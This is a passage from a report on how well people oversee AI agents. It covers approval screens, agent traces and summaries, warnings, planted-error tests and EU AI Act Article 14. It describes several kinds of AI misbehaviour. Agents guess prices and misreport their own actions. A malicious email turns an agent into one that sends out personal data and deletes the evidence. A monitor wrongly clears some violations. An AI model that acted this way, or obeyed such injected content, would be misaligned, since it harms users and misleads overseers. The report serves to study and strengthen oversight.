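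People also approved fewer sound requests with each richer screen. By a rough estimate from the signal detection formulas in the first section, they were both better at telling harmful requests from sound ones and more inclined to reject. From the short description to the ledger, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. If people had only become more inclined to reject, and had refused as many sound requests as the ledger group did, their catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%, rather than to the 76% seen with the ledger.

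Whether that improvement justifies the extra review time and wrongly stopped actions depends on how common harmful requests are. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful actions and 58 more sound ones, and add almost five hours of review time. In practice, reviewers who rarely see a harmful request would probably reject fewer requests of both kinds. A designer might reasonably use the ledger only for actions that are hard to undo.

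The ledger showed no advantage over the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where it should have been most useful. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each, though these numbers are too small to show that the ledger fails there. If an agent copies rows into a working file, merges that file into a spreadsheet and exports the spreadsheet as the attachment, a single sentence may leave out the link the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

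### How the ledger knows what is in a file

The statements about consequences in the volunteer experiment were correct. A working product would have to generate such statements itself, so Hossain and colleagues also built and tested a monitor to do this.

The monitor records each action the agent takes and tracks which files each new file may have drawn on. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it. This rule is deliberately cautious because it applies whether or not the agent copied anything from those sources. A file of totals would be traced to the raw invoices just as a file of copied rows would, so a reviewer needs to see the underlying event, which shows whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns a verdict of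 allowed, violation or unknown.

The monitor flagged 107 of the 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, marked 6 as unknown and wrongly cleared 7. At 120 matching points where the action was sound, it raised 5 false alerts and marked 2 as unknown. It flagged a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40). When the researchers withheld some of the records, it flagged only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

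As an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, the monitor cut forbidden actions from 110 to 13 in 240 attacked runs by two small language models. Completed sound tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The gate prevented a larger share of harm than any of the four screens, although the two experiments used different cases. Anthropic's classifier similarly outperformed its testers. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing. The reviewer would then spend time on the few requests the software can't settle.

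The 7 violations that the monitor wrongly cleared are a harder problem, because nothing on the reviewer's screen would mark them as doubtful.

### A sensible process with a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to improve a different kind of record in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and leaves a trace, a running account of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

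In the first study, people used the ordinary trace while running several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with two children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three arrived at the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed that.

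The trace could also be wrong about what the agent had done. In a pizza-ordering task, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the browser showed two.

People found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. For the aquarium question, the flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

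| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments when the agent's answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgments when the agent's answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The specification did best, but each summary came with its own three tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. It also took the longest. People who used it felt cut off from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often.

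When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". For the aquarium, the sensible process is to look up the pass prices and the ticket prices, multiply the tickets by four and subtract. An agent can follow this plan exactly and still give a wrong answer because it guessed one of the prices. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent looked them up or guessed. The plan shows that the agent understood the question, but gives little evidence of whether it found the prices. GPT-4's fluent rationales misled the screeners at MIT Solve in a similar way.

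People also needed to see the agent's process. Several found errors by noticing that a step was missing, such as checking whether a reviewer of a hiking trail had brought a child. Others were suspicious when the agent approached the task differently than they would have.

### Ticks that made people more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The design marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had found too little information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement opened the passage and screenshot behind it, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. In each set of four, two of the agent's answers were wrong.

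| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgments out of 48. People found errors faster with the new design, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. The new design's two extra correct judgments came from sound answers that nobody rejected.

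The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an employer could have used low confidence as a reason to check the answer again. With the new design, the two groups were about equally sure. The study was small and its intervals are wide, but the interval for the change in confidence in wrongly accepted answers just excludes zero.

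The ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. A reviewer who relied on the ticks was trusting the agent's report, even though the ticks looked like an independent check. One participant said that a tick leaves no room for doubt and makes the system seem "100% confident". The ledger avoids this fault because it is built from recorded actions rather than the agent's account, which is a good reason to build summaries that way wherever possible.

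Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it skipped and what it searched for but didn't find. The list of assumptions met part of that need, and some people used it to find errors. "Child ticket price estimated" would be a more useful line on the aquarium screen than another tick.

### A notice, a reminder and an alert

A better summary helps only a reviewer who stops to read it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings would make people notice that an attacker had turned their agent against them. On HAT-Lab, a platform built for the study, 303 people used an agent for everyday and professional tasks, all of which contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a candidate's CV made the agent rank that candidate too highly. In another, a malicious email made the agent collect personal details from other messages, send them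 to the attacker and delete the evidence.

Each person saw one of three warnings. The first was a one-time notice at the start. The second was a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious. This alert stopped the work and required the person to acknowledge it.

| | One-time notice | Constant reminder | Interrupting alert |
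|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed something unusual | 8.6% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Group size in the description of the method | 101 | 103 | 99 |
| Group size in the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |

The paper's method and results give different group sizes. If the percentages were shares of people, they would add up to about 43 people with the sizes in the results and about 54 with those in the method, but the paper reports that 85 of the 303 people noticed something. The percentages are more likely to be shares of tasks, since each person did three tasks and had to notice only one attack to be among the 85. The conflict also affects how far the comparison can be trusted, because random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60.

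Noticing an attack also doesn't mean stopping it. Li and colleagues used a questionnaire that asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and they counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Someone could send the manipulated cover letter, answer "unsure" and still count as having noticed. People who had just dismissed an alert about suspicious output also had an obvious reason to say something was unusual. On a stricter measure, the share who could correctly describe the attack was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The alert did convey something, but most attacks still went unexplained.

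Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure how often people wrongly reject safe output. A product would first need software that recognises suspicious output, and would sometimes interrupt people when nothing was wrong.

The alert's effect varied greatly between tasks. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% when the agent compared travel options, and from 9.3% to 15% when it handled email. The percentages for the alert are imprecise because they probably come from about 20 people per task, but the differences may reflect how easy each attack was to check. In the cover letter attack, the agent wrote "Universität" for "University", which anyone could see by rereading the letter. In the travel attack,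 it added $10 to a competing company's fare, so a suspicious user would have had to look up the real fare elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption works best when checking is easy. An alert about the travel fare should therefore include a link to the competing company's own price.

IT professionals and experienced programmers were no better than others at noticing attacks. With the one-time notice, they noticed 6.8% of attacks, while others noticed 9.6%. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed the attack. Li and colleagues argue that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and assume it is honest, though the differences between the groups are small.

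### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

HAT-Lab measured cases in which people noticed a problem but did not stop the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people can also stop an agent without noticing what is wrong. The study used web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, doing eight others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

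Tang and colleagues write that people avoided the manipulation more often as overseers in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two.

Operator deserves much of the credit. When the researchers tested it without a person, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. In the other five tasks it stopped to ask the user for confirmation. The overseers' results for those five show how people did on the decisions Operator would normally hand to them:

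| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked to share data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people. On average, overseers avoided these five manipulations about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. A pause seems to have helped most when the problem was a box or a sentence on the page, and less when people had to find disguised information. Registration may have seemed too normal to question, and one participant said that some websites require an account before you can post.

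Overseers often avoided the manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The study counts this as a success, and it does protect the user, but the user also goes without the purchase or subscription. Strom's warfarin trial had a similar limitation with abandoned orders.

People noticed manipulation less often when they oversaw the agent, reporting none in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. "I did not even see other ones", one said. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its browser on the other, and eight people described switching between the two and missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, including one who assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

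Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals". They recommend marking on the page itself what the agent read, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. On the page with the ticked box, highlighting the box would give the reviewer more information than a general request to confirm. But it would also draw attention away from everything the agent failed to highlight, as Seow's restrictive decision aid did.

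### A passing check as reassurance

Programmers often rely on automatic tests to check whether an agent's code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment described the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

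People failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects, and after 34 of those failures they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

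Even when true, "All checks passed" can therefore do as much damage as a wrong green tick. A screen could limit this by showing what the checks left out, such as "no test included a refund". Dissanayake and colleagues recommend highlighting untested requirements but did not test the idea.

In the experiment, an interruption also seemed to keep people alert only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the decline in blocked commands over a session in Anthropic's study. Warnings may also raise awareness without a lasting change in behaviour. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser extension that flagged risky responses. Nearly all said they had become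 more aware of possible harms, but changes in their trust and behaviour were mixed. A designer should probably place a warning at the action it concerns instead of relying on an earlier one.

### Testing with wrong summaries

Warnings can even reassure people. In HAT-Lab, people who saw the reminder or the alert but noticed no attack often trusted AI systems more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warnings as a sign that the agent was being monitored. That inference is reasonable if the warning system catches most attacks, but it is dangerous when the system misses one, because people can then take the absence of an alert as evidence that the action is safe.

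Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in the ledger and call its summary "a new point of trust". A summary becomes one when reviewers stop opening the evidence beneath it, which they have good reason to do because the summary is meant to save them that work and is usually right. Links to the evidence make checking possible, but they help only if reviewers open them.

Researchers still need to test reviewers with summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete, which Hossain and colleagues name as a next step. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study came closest, because some ticks could repeat the agent's mistakes, but it did not compare correct ticks with incorrect ones. A proper test would show all reviewers the same harmful request, but give some an accurate summary, some a falsely reassuring one and some only the log. It would also pair sound requests with summaries that raise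 false alarms, to measure how much good work reviewers block as a result.

In Hossain's experiment, reviewers caught 75.8% of harmful requests with correct summaries and 67.5% with the log. In the worst case, reviewers would catch none of the harmful requests that came with a falsely reassuring summary. The ledger would still do at least as well as the log if no more than about 11% of harmful requests came with one. The monitor wrongly cleared 7 of 120 violations, or about 6%, which is within that limit. With records missing, it failed to flag 36% of cumulative violations. Some of those may have been marked unknown, but if it had cleared even a third of them, the ledger would have lost its advantage.

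The order of the cases would also matter. Reviewers who see a wrong summary in their first few decisions may still be opening the evidence, so a trial would be more realistic if the wrong summary came after a long run of correct ones.

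## Planting known errors to test reviewers

An employer can also test reviewers during ordinary work by planting errors in it. On the file screen, the tool might occasionally show a made-up request to email customer records to a stranger. It records whether the reviewer clicks Allow or Deny, and may then reveal that the request was a test. Because the employer knows the right answer in advance, it can calculate how often a reviewer catches planted errors. It normally can't calculate a catch rate for real requests, because nobody knows how many harmful ones the reviewer has let through. The tool must block the planted email even if the reviewer clicks Allow, just as the dangerous command shown to Anthropic's 1,053 testers never ran.

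### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used this method for more than 20 years. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a planted image gets a message saying so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted images must retrain.

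The planted images are also meant to keep screeners alert, because people miss rare things more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) explains that when targets are rare, people answer faster, look at fewer objects and become less willing to report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people still missed rare targets more often even though they had to wait before answering.

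Becker and colleagues tested planted targets with students who searched screens of similar shapes for a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 trials with planted targets, 80% of them the same letter. Students then found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary trials that contained it, up from 70.5%. Detection of the other letter did not improve significantly. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and detection of the other did not improve at all. Based on eye tracking, this was probably because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often.

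False alarms did not rise, but they almost never happened in this simple task. They might rise in AI review, where sound and harmful outputs can look alike. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes earlier research that tried seven ways to reduce missed targets. Only bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

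### Experts who doubted the AI

The same method can test people who review an AI's judgments. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) tested it with an AI that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed with each rating, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, creating 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings.

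| | Planted errors | Sound AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Expert revised their own rating | 21% | 17% |

If disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

The experts' revisions barely differed between planted errors and sound AI ratings. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI rating without changing their own. In this experiment, keeping the original rating could be the right response. If an expert rated a video 4, disagreed with a planted AI rating of 1 and kept the 4, they had correctly rejected the error.

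In many other review tools, the AI's rating stands unless the reviewer changes it. An expert who doubts the AI's rating of 1 but leaves it in place therefore lets the error through. As in HAT-Lab, reviewers can notice a problem without stopping it, so the tool has to record their decision as well as their doubt. On the file screen, it has to check whether the file went out, even if the reviewer reported a concern about it.

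### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Planted errors can also show whether people check an AI's work less carefully than a person's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each already marked right or wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

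| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%, but made no significant difference for lenient grades. Teachers missed the fair grade by a wide margin whoever had proposed the 5, so most of the error was unrelated to AI.

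Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. Its statistical analysis attributes much of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, but it also reports that teachers thought the human grader was more able in both the harsh and the lenient case.

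EduPanel's experts also caught 40% of the ratings that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous, although with only 17 and 9 such errors, respectively, the difference could be due to chance. An employer should plant both kinds of error. On the file screen, some tests could pair a harmless file with "Recommended: deny" to see whether reviewers block good work because the software recommended it.

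### How many planted errors a test needs

Each Greek teacher saw only one wrong grade. That is enough to compare large groups but reveals almost nothing about a particular teacher. To estimate one reviewer's catch rate with 95% confidence, the number of planted errors needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the catch rate and m is the margin of error. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 384.

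If 2% of a reviewer's items contain planted errors, the reviewer must review 4,800 items to encounter 96 planted errors. That takes 24 working days at 200 items a day, but more than four and a half years at 20 items a week. Planting errors in 10% of items would shorten the slower reviewer's time to 48 weeks. However, a reviewer would then spend a tenth of the time on fake cases and might come to expect far more errors than the real work contains. Early results are a poor estimate, because a reviewer who catches 5 of the first 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

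An employer with few cases can combine results instead. If twelve reviewers each see eight planted errors, the employer gets 96 results, enough to estimate the team's average but not to identify its weakest member. The errors should also vary. EduPanel's experts made 312 judgments of planted errors, but they were all judging the same 26 errors, so the results are weaker evidence about other errors than judgments of 312 different errors would be.

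To test whether a new screen helps, an employer needs about 192 planted errors for each screen to estimate the difference between two catch rates near 50% to within 10 points. It also needs cases known to be sound, because otherwise it can't tell whether reviewers have become better at spotting errors or are just flagging more cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 errors and 100 sound cases typically measure d′, which is how well reviewers distinguish errors from sound cases, to within about 0.5. Using 400 sound cases narrows this to about 0.3, because false alarms are rare and it takes many sound cases to estimate their rate.

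Airports face a related problem when they rank screeners. Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners and found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This standard differs from a 10-point margin, although the required sample sizes are close. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

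The images also have to be hard enough that screeners' scores differ. Hofer and Schwaninger found that even seven months of data from 333 cabin-baggage screeners were not enough to distinguish reliably between them, probably because nearly all the screeners caught nearly all the images.

### Testing the whole chain at AI companies

The small number of cases that people review is a serious obstacle to planting errors at AI companies, where software does most of the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of the activity of companies' internal AI agents reaches dedicated human safety review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, chosen after software has filtered and summarised the flags.

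Reading only 50 could be enough if the software passes on the right ones. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, propose testing this by planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change that hides a way in for attackers. The company would count how many flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the report, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

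The whole chain can perform much worse than any one part. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, the filter passes half of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 44% of the flaws they see, as EduPanel's experts did. Reviewers would then catch about 20% of all the planted flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.44).

Measuring the human part precisely would be slow. At 50 records a week, people would need nearly two weeks to review 96 records with planted flaws. If only one record in 20 had a planted flaw, the test would take about nine months.

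Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long it takes people to stop a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run. A test that measured only the time until somebody noticed would have missed most of the delay.

Their third proposal is to plant flawed recommendations among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and count how often people override them. This would directly measure rubber-stamping, but such decisions are rare, so a company would struggle to collect enough results.

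### Whether people can still check without the software

A reviewer who does well with an AI monitor may do badly when it fails. In September 2026, Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its human checkers in practice. A better automatic checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in it. Their simulation compares three checkers:

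| Automatic checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the model. In the long run, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%, against 15.0% with the worst), so letting skills decline can be a reasonable choice, but it is a poor one if a single error during a failure could be disastrous.

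The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study of clinics that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the clinics introduced AI, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients could explain some of the fall.

Retraining that starts after a failure can't help with decisions made before it takes effect. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. Some professions therefore require regular practice. Reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Gan and Gan suggest similarly requiring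 checkers to do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular tests with the software switched off. Planted errors could provide cases for these tests where natural errors are too rare.

### Errors that look planted, and errors nobody planted

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners judge 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted images, but they would probably catch a smaller share of real weapons.

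Even so, at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. So planted errors can help compare reviewers even when they overstate everyone's performance. An employer could check its own planted errors the same way, by having an outside team occasionally attempt a realistic attack.

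Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. A company that plants only wrong addresses doesn't learn whether reviewers would notice a hidden sheet of salaries. The company may also teach reviewers to look mainly at addresses, as Becker's students looked mainly for the letter that appeared most often.

Test designers may leave out even an error they foresee because it is hard to test fairly. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that experts could not verify from the video itself. Yet one of their videos, on cell division, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. A test that leaves out such errors will overstate how well reviewers handle specialised material. To include them, an employer would need a specialist to prepare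 and check the cases.

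## What the EU AI Act requires of review tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively. Many of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, covers the interface reviewers use as well as the reviewers themselves.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of what people use it for (Annex III). The uses in Annex III include education, credit scoring, public services and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent would normally be outside both lists, so Article 14 would not govern its approval prompts.

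The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

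### Article 14 as a specification

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires developers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It then sets out more specific duties.

| The reviewer must be able to | What the tool has to offer | What the text leaves open |
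|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Known weaknesses, and a view of how the system is behaving | How detailed this is, and whether it appears for each case |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Reminders, training or both | Whether reviewers must actually over-rely less |
| Interpret outputs correctly | The meaning of each score or label | Whether each output needs an explanation |
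| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | A way to decide otherwise in any situation | How much work an override may take |
| Intervene in or stop the system | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | How quickly it must work |

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool with minor consequences may need less than a complex one.

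The duties can conflict. A developer might add a fluent explanation to each output to help reviewers interpret it, but at MIT Solve such explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The word "remain" in the second duty suggests that a notice on the first day is not enough. In HAT-Lab, people noticed the fewest attacks when their only warning was a notice at the start.

The override duty limits how far a designer can restrict reviewers. It applies "in any particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with a menu of permitted reasons that has no "other" option. A hard stop that only a manager can lift is less clear, because an employer could argue that the manager is the person overseeing the system. The manager would then need the same information and training as any other reviewer.

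Stopping an AI system safely may take more than a stop button. If a benefits office switches off its AI halfway through the month, families still need their payments. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency recommends a continuity plan alongside the stop mechanism (AESIA, 2025).

The strictest duty covers remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement is a hard stop in this report's terms. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

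If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If each rejects 10% of true matches, at least one of them will reject 19%, so the second check also blocks more correct identifications. The benefit shrinks if the same lookalikes fool both people, and could shrink further if the second checker sees the first one's answer. The text uses the word "separately" but does not specify whether the second checker may see that answer.

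### Who has to do what

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

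Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division is poorly suited to overreliance. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, time pressure and accountability, which also affect how closely people check. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning awareness of overreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that the deployer has a similar duty for the causes it controls. Otherwise, a deployer could give reviewers an excellent screen but only 20 seconds per case.

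### Is awareness enough?

The Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias. But it requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of this tendency. On a narrow reading, a provider could meet that requirement by including a sentence about the bias in the manual.

There is some justification for requiring so little, since researchers still disagree about what causes overreliance and what reduces it, and a remedy can go too far. Because the duty mentions only overreliance, a worried provider might encourage reviewers to doubt everything, which would harm people whose sound applications they then reject. The European Parliament had earlier called for "safety by design" and training to overcome automation bias, but the recital on oversight in the final Act does not repeat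 this. On a narrow reading, the omission could be deliberate.

Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Raising awareness would be pointless if it did not reduce overreliance, so they argue that providers, and ideally deployers, should have to use measures that research supports.

There is also a philosophical argument for changing the design. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, where people don't look at evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, where they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They cite a flight simulation in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

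A warning about overreliance might prompt someone with the weak form of automation bias to look at the instruments, but it is less useful to a pilot who has already looked at them and trusts the checklist more. Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction with "reflection machines", which prompt people to think about their decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the system's advice. They also hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. A duty to raise awareness of automation bias would not prevent those errors.

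The experiments in earlier sections support the case for design, since reviewers who were only warned still missed most attacks, and some forcing designs reduced overreliance. But the experiments do not identify one design that a law could safely prescribe everywhere. Requiring providers to measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate would let designers choose their methods, and would show when a tool had only made reviewers more suspicious.

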